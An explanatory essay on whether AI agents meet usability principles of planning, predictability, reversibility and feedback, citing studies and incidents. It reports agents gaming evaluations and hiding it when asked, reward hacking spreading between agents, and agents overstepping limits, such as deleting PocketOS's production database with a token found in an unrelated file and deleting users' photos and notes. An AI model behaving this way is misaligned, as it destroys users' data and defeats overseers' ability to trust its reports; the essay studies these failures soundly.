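A plan shows the user how the agent has understood the request. In De Masi's example, a user asks an agent to check what people type into a web form. The agent proposes to check email addresses and password strength and to update the tests. The user drops the password check, adds a rule that usernames must be unique, and approves the new plan. The user might not have thought of either change without seeing the agent's first plan.

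The main experiment on this is less encouraging. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as payments and travel bookings, and let about half of them edit its plans. In one task, the plan combined two actions in one step, and the agent missed a transaction. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But editing tended to make good plans worse. In one task with a good plan, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it. Editing also made the tasks more mentally demanding and frustrating, and many participants trusted flawed plans because they looked plausible. Agents write better plans now, which leaves less for users to fix but may make the remaining errors harder to spot.

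Plans can also leave out what the user most needs to check. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' work on software problems with a validated list of points to settle before coding. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make a change, but only 41.6% of those about constraints and how to verify the result.

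A plan that said only "delete stale branches" would be no clearer than the original request. If the plan listed each branch by name and marked the ones on the server, the user could cross off any that should be kept before the agent deleted anything.

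## Whether users can predict what an agent will do

A user can approve a plan that lists every branch and still not know whether the agent will follow it. Shneiderman wants users to have a clear predictive model of what their actions will produce. "Clear predictive model" has only one sensible meaning when someone drags a letter into a folder, but at least four when someone gives an agent a job.

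### Four meanings of predictability

Suppose the user types the request to fix auth.ts twice, in two identical copies of the project. The agent could be predictable in any of these senses:

- Same steps: it makes the same tool calls in the same order both times.
- Same result: both runs succeed or both fail, by whatever route.
- Foreseeable success: the user can tell in advance whether the agent will get this job right.
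- Known bounds: whatever else it does, the agent stays within limits the user knows about, such as leaving the test file alone.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an agent that breaks the login page every time is consistent in its results. Another agent may take different steps on every run but never change the tests.

Shneiderman's principle concerns what the user can tell beforehand, so it requires foreseeable success and known bounds. It doesn't require the agent to take the same steps each time, as Shneiderman in effect conceded when he told Maes that algorithms could run out of the user's sight. Getting the same result matters indirectly, because ten successful repairs are a reason to expect an eleventh only if similar requests tend to produce similar results. The steps matter when they have effects of their own, such as an email sent to a customer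 during the task, or when an auditor has to check how a decision was made.

### Why runs differ

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable piece.

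That doesn't remove the variation. Computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a busy server may group its calculations differently from a quiet one. If two candidates for the next piece are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, but the same agent still often solved a task on one run and failed it on another.

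The agent's surroundings change as well. A website gets a new layout, a colleague edits a file, or a service times out. Companies also replace the model behind a product, so what a user learned from last month's version may no longer apply.

Small differences between runs grow in an agent's loop because each result affects the next choice. If one run opens the test file first and another opens the code first, they may try different fixes and be working on different files by the twentieth tool call.

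### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n steps all succeed is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will get through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right will do so 90% of the time. The first agent's chance falls below half after 69 steps, and the second's after about 690. Small improvements in the success rate of each step therefore make a large difference to long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps.

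But the formula treats every mistake as fatal, and agents can notice and repair mistakes, for instance by rerunning the tests after an edit. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and repairs nine in ten of them. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Each repair also adds a detour, which makes the agent's steps harder to predict. An agent that recovers well may therefore produce very consistent results even though the steps it takes vary.

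Dependence between mistakes can also make things worse. An agent that takes "old branches" to mean the remote ones can list, select and delete them without a technical error. Its checks won't help if they rest on the same misreading. The formula is best treated as a warning about unchecked chains of steps, but it is a poor forecast for an agent that has reliable tests to run.

### Running the same tasks five times

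Rabanser and colleagues measured how much agents vary in practice by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service work, including talking to customers, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the researchers used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the requests, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

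They scored the agents on twelve metrics. Seven of these concern consistency and predictability, and each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best:

| Metric | What it asks | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Does the agent always succeed or always fail at a given task? | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, averaged over tasks |
| Mix of actions | Does it use each kind of action about as often on every run? | 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) between pairs of runs |
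| Order of actions | Does it act in the same sequence? | 1 minus the average number of changes that turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the length of the longer one |
| Resource consistency | Does it cost about the same each time? | A score that falls from 1 towards 0 as cost, time and the like vary more relative to their averages |
| Calibration | When it reports 80% confidence, is it right 80% of the time? | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, among runs with similar confidence |
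| Discrimination | Is it more confident when it has succeeded? | The share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Brier score | How good is its confidence overall? | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0 |

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Every model did poorly on this metric. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, so one success was weak evidence that the next attempt would succeed.

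Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". Suppose a second run of the auth.ts job made the same five tool calls as the first, but opened a file before running the tests instead of after. The mix of actions would match perfectly, but the order would score 0.6, because turning one sequence of five into the other takes two changes. A user who cares only about the result can ignore that difference, but order would matter a great deal if the agent backed up a database after changing it instead of before.

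Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger, more capable ones, possibly because a larger model can solve a task in more ways. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the structured tasks in τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier. Companies sell general-purpose agents for work that is more like the tasks in GAIA.

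The models' stated confidence became noticeably better calibrated, and Claude models did particularly well. But an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which results to check. For that, the agent needs discrimination, which means reporting higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The researchers also asked for the agent's confidence after it had finished. A warning at that point can still keep a user from relying on a bad answer, but Shneiderman's principle calls for users to know what to expect before the agent acts.

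The results on bounds were better. On τ-bench, recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Severe violations were rare, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Agents also handled failed tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. A customer would not expect "end my plan" to get a different result from "cancel my subscription".

The study covers only two benchmarks, uses one agent program for each, and relies on another AI model to judge rule violations. Its models also predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. These newer models may be more consistent, but the previous two years of results give little reason to expect it.

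### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gives users a different basis for prediction by measuring tasks by how long they would take a person. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its software tasks, mostly by paying professionals to do them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates human time to the agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. These times measure how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish much faster.

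Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values, which come from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

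Someone who gave Mythos Preview a series of jobs like METR's that would each take an expert 17 hours should have expected about half to fail. To cut failures to one in five, the user would have had to choose jobs that take an expert about three hours. One failure in five may be fine for drafts that somebody will read, but it is far too many for an agent that pays invoices unchecked. METR doesn't report the job length at which the model would succeed 99% of the time, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

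The model with the longer 50% horizon isn't always the safer choice. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon nearly twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but a shorter 80% horizon. The estimates are uncertain enough that the order at 80% could easily be reversed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, and the 80% horizon is still four to ten times shorter, then GPT-6 Astra would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person roughly four to ten hours. This rough extrapolation suggests that users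 can now hand over about a day's work with the confidence they had for an hour's work in early 2026.

A user can't tell from either horizon which jobs will fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to its 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. Since the results were consistent on about two-thirds of the tasks, a user could have made good predictions after trying similar jobs, but not from the length of the task alone.

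The gap between the horizons also shows that pⁿ is the wrong model. If longer tasks only meant more independent steps, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every agent. The ratios in the table range from about four to ten. Agents fail more often on short tasks than the formula predicts, and less often on long ones. Repairs would help explain the lower failure rate on long tasks, and differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length would help explain both results.

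The time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI rose steadily with task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder. Time horizons also depend on rough estimates of how long people take. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in those estimates moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely changed the doubling time.

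METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A user whose job has no clear pass mark can expect less from an agent than the horizons suggest.

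### Cheating as a failure of known bounds

In June 2026, METR couldn't produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Metavert reports that the 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A user who checks only whether the tests pass can't tell whether the model completed the task or cheated.

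In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat. It tests each of 20 models in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent was asked to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report.

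GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, the best Gemini 4 model in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These estimates are imprecise because the scenarios ran in 11 environments with five repeats of each variant. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be explained by this imprecision.

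The spread means that agents have no typical bounds for users to rely on. Two products with the same text box and stop button could differ nearly eightyfold in how often they cheat. An update can also change an agent's bounds. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was an improvement, but a user who had learned what to expect from the older model would have had to learn again.

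A low rate of cheating also adds up over many runs. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of runs and the runs were independent, there would be about a 55% chance that it cheated at least once in 100 jobs. The real chance may be lower, because everyday work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do.

The rate could be higher when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 94% of teammates who saw it also cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Users may therefore be able to predict little about a team from a rate that Gray Swan measured for one agent.

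Asking the agent what it did isn't a dependable remedy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Agents have also crossed their bounds outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports from users. An AI classifier rated most of them negligible or minor and 121 severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The user reports are unverified, and neither collection counts the runs that went well, so they can't show how often an ordinary user should expect this behavior.

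### The comparison with colleagues

People often give work to colleagues without knowing how they will do it. Maes, for example, didn't want to know how a mechanic would fix her engine. It may therefore seem unfair to require an agent's methods to be predictable as well as its results.

Comparing an agent to a colleague shows that it needn't follow the same steps each time, which Shneiderman's principle doesn't require anyway. The other demands still apply, because a manager who delegates to a colleague relies on them. The manager has seen the colleague's earlier work and expects the next piece to be similar. A good colleague tells the manager before the deadline if they are unsure about something. The manager also trusts the colleague not to do things that hardly anyone in the job would do, and so doesn't think to forbid them.

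Agents are weaker on each count. Their results vary between identical attempts, and rewording a request can make the results worse. On open-ended tasks, their confidence doesn't reliably indicate which answers are wrong. The agent at Bottleneck Labs was following an instruction to make money when it billed strangers for work it had not done. Most employees would understand that such an instruction excludes fraud.

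One advantage agents have over human colleagues is that a company can make them repeat the same task 500 times in isolation before giving them any real work. An employer can't ask that of a job candidate. Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must reach first. But the researchers didn't have people repeat the tasks, and people are inconsistent too, so the study doesn't show how much more consistent a human colleague would have been.

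How much unpredictability users can tolerate depends on whether errors are caught before they cause harm. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest could be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but would be unacceptable running alone. A programmer with good tests can accept a good deal of variation, since a failed attempt requires little more than a second try. The owner of an agent-run shop has no such tests and learns about failures from customers.

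Known bounds are the easiest kind of predictability to supply from outside the model. If the software around an agent prevents it from writing to auth.test.ts, the agent can't change the tests in that file, however it approaches the task and whichever model is running.

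## Which agent actions can be undone

Hard limits stop only the mistakes that somebody foresaw. For the rest, Shneiderman's principles rely on actions being reversible. Undoing a change is fairly simple in a word processor, because the program that makes the change also keeps the record needed to undo it. An agent makes many of its changes in systems that belong to somebody else, such as an airline's booking service or a colleague's inbox, and those systems differ in which changes can be undone.

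### Four classes of action

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) divide agents' actions into four classes, according to what it takes to reverse them:

- Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file or searching for flights.
- A reversible action has an exact opposite. An agent that creates a file can delete it.
- A compensable action has no exact opposite, but the agent can make its effects acceptable at a cost. It can cancel a booking for a fee, or follow a mistaken email with a correction.
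- An irreversible action has no remedy, or none that anyone would pay for. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that nobody had copied.

They then define the reversibility ratio of a task, written ρ, as the share of the agent's available tools that belong to the first two classes:

ρ = (tools that change nothing + reversible tools) ÷ all tools

Suppose an agent that arranges business trips has these eight tools, adapted from the paper's travel scenario:

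| Tool | Class |
|---|---|
| Search for flights and hotels | Changes nothing |
| Check visa rules | Changes nothing |
| Write a draft itinerary | Reversible |
| Write a packing list | Reversible |
| Email the itinerary | Compensable |
| Book a flight | Compensable |
| Book a hotel | Compensable |
| Make a payment | Irreversible |

Four of the eight are in the first two classes, so ρ = 4/8 = 0.5. If the email tool could only save drafts, it would count as reversible and ρ would rise to 5/8 = 0.625.

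The ratio counts each tool once, however often the agent uses it. An agent might search forty times and make one payment. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are difficult or impossible to undo, which here would be ten in a run of twenty steps. This inference holds only if the risky tools' share of the agent's actions is at least as large as their share of its tools.

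General-purpose agents are a bigger problem for the ratio. A coding agent's terminal is a single tool, but it can list files, create them, send an email or delete a database, so it belongs to all four classes. The ratio works much better for an agent with a fixed set of narrow tools.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on circumstances. Deleting a shared branch from a server is reversible if a colleague still has a copy, but otherwise it may not be. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts some actions as reversible only while a stated condition holds. It gives a compensable action a score between 0 and 1 that falls as the loss grows. Someone has to write these rules by hand for each set of tools.

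### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

People often change their minds while an agent is working. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for how much of the work to undo when that happens. Suppose the agent has taken six steps to arrange a trip to a conference:

1. It searches for flights and hotels.
2. It checks the visa rules.
3. It writes a draft itinerary.
4. It books a flight.
5. It books a hotel in the city centre.
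6. It emails the itinerary to a colleague.

The user now says that the hotel must be within walking distance of the conference. Under the rule, the agent looks through its compensable and irreversible actions in order, finds the first one that conflicts with the new request, and goes back to just before it. The first conflict is the hotel booking, so the agent cancels the hotel, sends the colleague a correction, removes steps 5 and 6 from its working record, and plans again from the end of step 4. It keeps the flight and its search results.

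Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the least disruptive point to return to, assuming that going back further is always more disruptive. Returning to a later point would leave the wrong hotel booked, and returning to an earlier one would cancel a flight that didn't need to change. But their proof compares only points to return to. If the agent had booked the hotel before the flight, the rule would cancel both, because it reverses everything after the conflict, whereas a human travel agent would change only the hotel. The rule also does not act on conflicts in reversible work, so a draft itinerary that names the old hotel stays wrong until the agent detects the error.

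The researchers tried the rule on three simulated jobs of 13 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. They ran the model DeepSeek-V3 1,008 times and changed the request partway through. Another AI model scored the results from 1 to 5. These were the averages for the five main ways of responding:

| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps thrown away |
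|---|---|---|
| Know about it from the start (an ideal case) | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Accept the change but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Restarting wasted 14.6 times as many steps as rolling back, and the difference in quality could have been due to chance. The experiment's setup favored the rule, though, because the change always arrived right after the agent's first costly action and contradicted that action, so the agent rarely had to go back more than one step. In separate runs with a scripted stand-in for the model, the change arrived after the agent had taken all its costly actions, and rolling back wasted 2.1 steps, compared with 7.7 for restarting.

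Rolling back saved steps but used more computing than restarting. Runs with rollback processed about 137,000 tokens (small pieces of text) on average, compared with 117,000 for restarts. Both totals include the text that the AI judge processed and any checks for conflicts. Undoing the right things helps only if the agent can then make a sensible new plan. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rolling back scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change.

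The researchers also simulated the tools and labelled each one with its class in advance. A real agent has to find out whether the hotel accepts cancellations, and it may not do so until after it has booked.

### Restoring files

Git already gives programmers a powerful kind of undo. When they commit their work, Git records the state of the project's files so that they can return to it later. However, Git can't restore uncommitted work. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (yurukusa, 2026) describes reports from three unrelated users in April and May 2026 that Claude Code had destroyed their uncommitted work by running Git commands.

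Git also usually keeps its history inside the project folder, where an agent can delete it along with the files. That happened to a developer in September 2026, when Claude Code deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to repair a copy of the files and told it to leave the originals alone. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere on the disk. While clearing out the copy, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them to the originals and deleted the files there. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. The story comes from the developer's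 own Reddit post, which is no longer online.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he got them back only because the storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. Git and Dropbox both keep old versions of files, but recovery depended on whether the agent could delete those too.

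A checkpoint saves the state of the work automatically, so nobody has to remember to commit it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's record of the job each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, restore both, and continue with a note about what went wrong. If it restored only the files, it would carry on as though its later edits still existed.

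They tested this on 82 engineering assignments with GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it. Agents that could rewind completed more assignments than agents that continued from the error, restarted with notes from earlier attempts, or had every action screened for safety. But the test system told the agent which requirement it had failed after each submission, which a real user may not be able to do. The agent also chose when to rewind. That helps it finish the job, but Shneiderman wanted users to be able to reverse actions themselves, and for that they would need to see the checkpoints and pick one.

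AgentRewind covers only the files in the workspace. A snapshot of the agent's sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, can also save the state of the programs running there. Zhuang and colleagues cite one system that does this, DeltaBox. Neither method can take back a request that has already gone out to another service. An agent that goes back to a point before it sent an email may send the email again, unless its notes include the first one.

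### Delaying an action or compensating for it

Another approach is to wait before making a change permanent. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and databases, does this when a customer deletes a volume (a unit of disk storage) from its dashboard. Railway schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels within that time, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data.

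The delay doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion within two days, or if the agent ruins the data without deleting it, for instance by setting every price to zero. It may also cover only one way of deleting data. A computer's recycle bin, for example, keeps files that people delete in the file manager, but a delete command in the terminal normally bypasses it. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a man who asked an agent to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent used terminal commands to delete a folder of 15,000 to 27,000 family photos.

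An agent can also prepare an action and leave the last step to the user, for example by saving an email as a draft. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes to a project in the same way, so the user can review them, discard some, and apply the rest. Drafting works only when the agent can carry on without the result. An agent that needs a supplier's answer can't get it until the user sends the email. The draft also protects the user only until they approve it, and once sent, the email is as hard to take back as any other.

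When an action has already taken effect, the agent can try to compensate for it. The idea comes from the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described for databases in 1987. A saga breaks a long transaction into short steps and pairs each with another that compensates for it. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. Kang and colleagues describe two versions for agents. SagaLLM plans the compensating steps along with the job, while STRATUS records its actions so that a separate agent can undo them.

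Compensation does not fully restore the earlier state. There may be a cancellation fee, or a colleague may have already rearranged a meeting around the wrong itinerary. The compensating step can also fail. Compensation is harder for general-purpose agents than for database sagas, whose designers know all the steps beforehand. An agent that decides its steps as it goes must also work out how to reverse them, and it may misunderstand both the steps and the remedies.

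Researchers have paid little attention to undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any way of rolling something back. The 27 include systems that only correct a stored fact, and methods for undoing effects in the outside world were even rarer. The survey isn't a complete census, and it covers research, so commercial products may do better.

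### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An agent deleted the company's main database on April 24, 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed a token, a password for programs, which it found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

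The agent then sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the company instructions, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database along with the backups Railway kept with it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may well be true, but a model's explanation of what it did is also generated text and can be wrong.

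Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, he still didn't know whether the company could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and Cooper were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full".

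The accounts conflict on several points, including whether the recent backups survived. Crane wrote that they were gone. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. The data was recovered, so Railway was right that a copy existed, but Crane had no way to find or use it.

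Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab says customers could choose tokens with fewer permissions, but admits that Railway didn't make this option obvious. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports both a 30-hour outage and a two-day recovery. By the time Crane wrote his post, his customers were working again but three months of data were still missing, so "outage" describes only part of what happened.

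Before the incident, Railway's 48-hour delay applied to deletions from the dashboard but not to the API command that the agent used. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, and in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a staff member explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and to backups. PocketOS got its data back after millions of people saw a post about the loss and after a conversation with Railway's chief executive, but most users can't count on recovering data that way.

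### Whether reversibility belongs to the agent or to the systems it uses

Zhai and colleagues argue that reversibility is a property of the actions available to an agent. A better model can't unsend an email, so making actions easier to undo requires changing the tools. For example, deleting a volume on Railway was reversible through the dashboard but not through the API, until Railway made it reversible in both without any change to the model.

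The systems determine whether an action can be reversed, but the agent influences which actions happen and in what order, so it still affects how often anyone needs to undo something. A careful employee who came across a token in an unrelated file would probably have asked before using it. An agent can commit the existing work before it starts, book a refundable ticket, and leave payment until last. Zhai and colleagues also suggest putting off irreversible steps.

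Improving the systems seems the more dependable of the two, because a delay on deletion, unlike an instruction, works even when the agent has misunderstood its job. According to Crane, Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both told the agent to avoid destructive commands unless the user had asked for them, but the agent ran one anyway. He concluded that protection must be built into the API and the tokens rather than into text that the model is supposed to obey.

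Undo is harder to provide for a general-purpose agent than for a word processor. A word processor's designers controlled everything the program could change, so they could promise to undo all of it. Cursor's designers can save checkpoints of a user's files, but they can't add a 48-hour delay to every service the agent might use. A user who is promised an undo button should ask which systems it covers. At PocketOS, it would have had to cover a system that the agent could reach only because somebody had left a token where the agent could find it. Keeping a backup that the agent's account can't delete, as Dropbox did for Baude, requires much less cooperation from other companies than adding delays to their services.

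An agent could also refuse to do anything it can't undo. Kang and colleagues tested this in simulated customer service by blocking actions that couldn't be undone well enough. In the airline simulation, the block raised the average score of the four weaker agents by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the scores of the two stronger ones. In the shop simulation, it cut the score of Qwen3.5-27B, the best agent on the airline tasks, from 0.38 to 0.17. Scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of agent and industry. The scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, so the block may have been more useful than they suggest. Still, customers often want something final done, such as cancelling an order, and an agent that refuses isn't much help.

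### Messages, payments and disclosure

Some actions would stay irreversible even if every company followed Railway's example, because their effects are on people. Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic estimates that they make up about 0.8% of tool calls, but PocketOS lost its database to a single call.

Once someone has read a message, the sender can only correct it or apologise. The Bottleneck Labs agent that billed strangers for work it had not done could have withdrawn the invoices, but the recipients would already have spent time on them, and some might have paid.

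Payments are easier to protect at first, because a shop can reserve money on a customer's card and release it at little cost any time before collecting it. After a payment settles, getting the money back usually depends on the recipient. An honest shop may give a refund, but a fraudster who tricked the agent into paying won't.

Disclosure is the hardest kind of action to repair. If an agent leaks a password, the password's owner can change it so that the leaked one no longer works. Nobody can do the same for a medical record or the news of a planned merger. An agent can also disclose something through an action that seems harmless. Zhai and colleagues classify fetching a web page as an action that changes nothing, but the requested address can contain private data that the website's owner can then read. A web-fetching tool that is safe for looking up train times may therefore be unsafe once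 the agent has read a company's accounts.

Delaying messages and payments is often the best substitute for undo, since the user can still cancel them before they go out. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for one email, but it adds more than three hours to a negotiation in which the agent sends twenty. The delay also protects the user only if somebody looks at the messages during that time.

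## What users can see of an agent's work

Undo and delays help only users who notice a mistake, so both depend on informative feedback. An agent's feedback is informative if it shows the user what the agent has done, what that changed, and what remains to be done.

Movement on a screen may not show whether an agent is making progress or choosing correctly. OpenAI's Operator showed a pulsing circle while it processed a request, so a user could tell that it was busy but not whether it had made any progress. A stream of lines such as "clicking element" gives more detail, but a user still can't tell from it whether the agent picked the right flight.

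### Six forms of feedback

Most products combine several of these forms:

| Form | What it reveals | What it omits | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live action log | The agent's tool calls, in order | Which calls mattered | Grows with the run, to hundreds of entries |
| Displayed reasoning | The agent's stated grounds for a step | Any influence the agent didn't put into words | Usually the longest |
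| Plan with progress marks | The intended steps, and which ones the agent counts as finished | How well it did them, and anything it did outside the plan | Under a minute |
| Summary | What the agent presents as the main results | Whatever the agent overlooked or left out | A minute or two |
| List of file changes | Which files and lines differ from before | Effects outside the files, and changes the agent should have made but didn't | Seconds for the names, hours for every line of a large change |
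| Test results | Whether the code passes particular checks | Anything no test covers | Seconds if everything passes |

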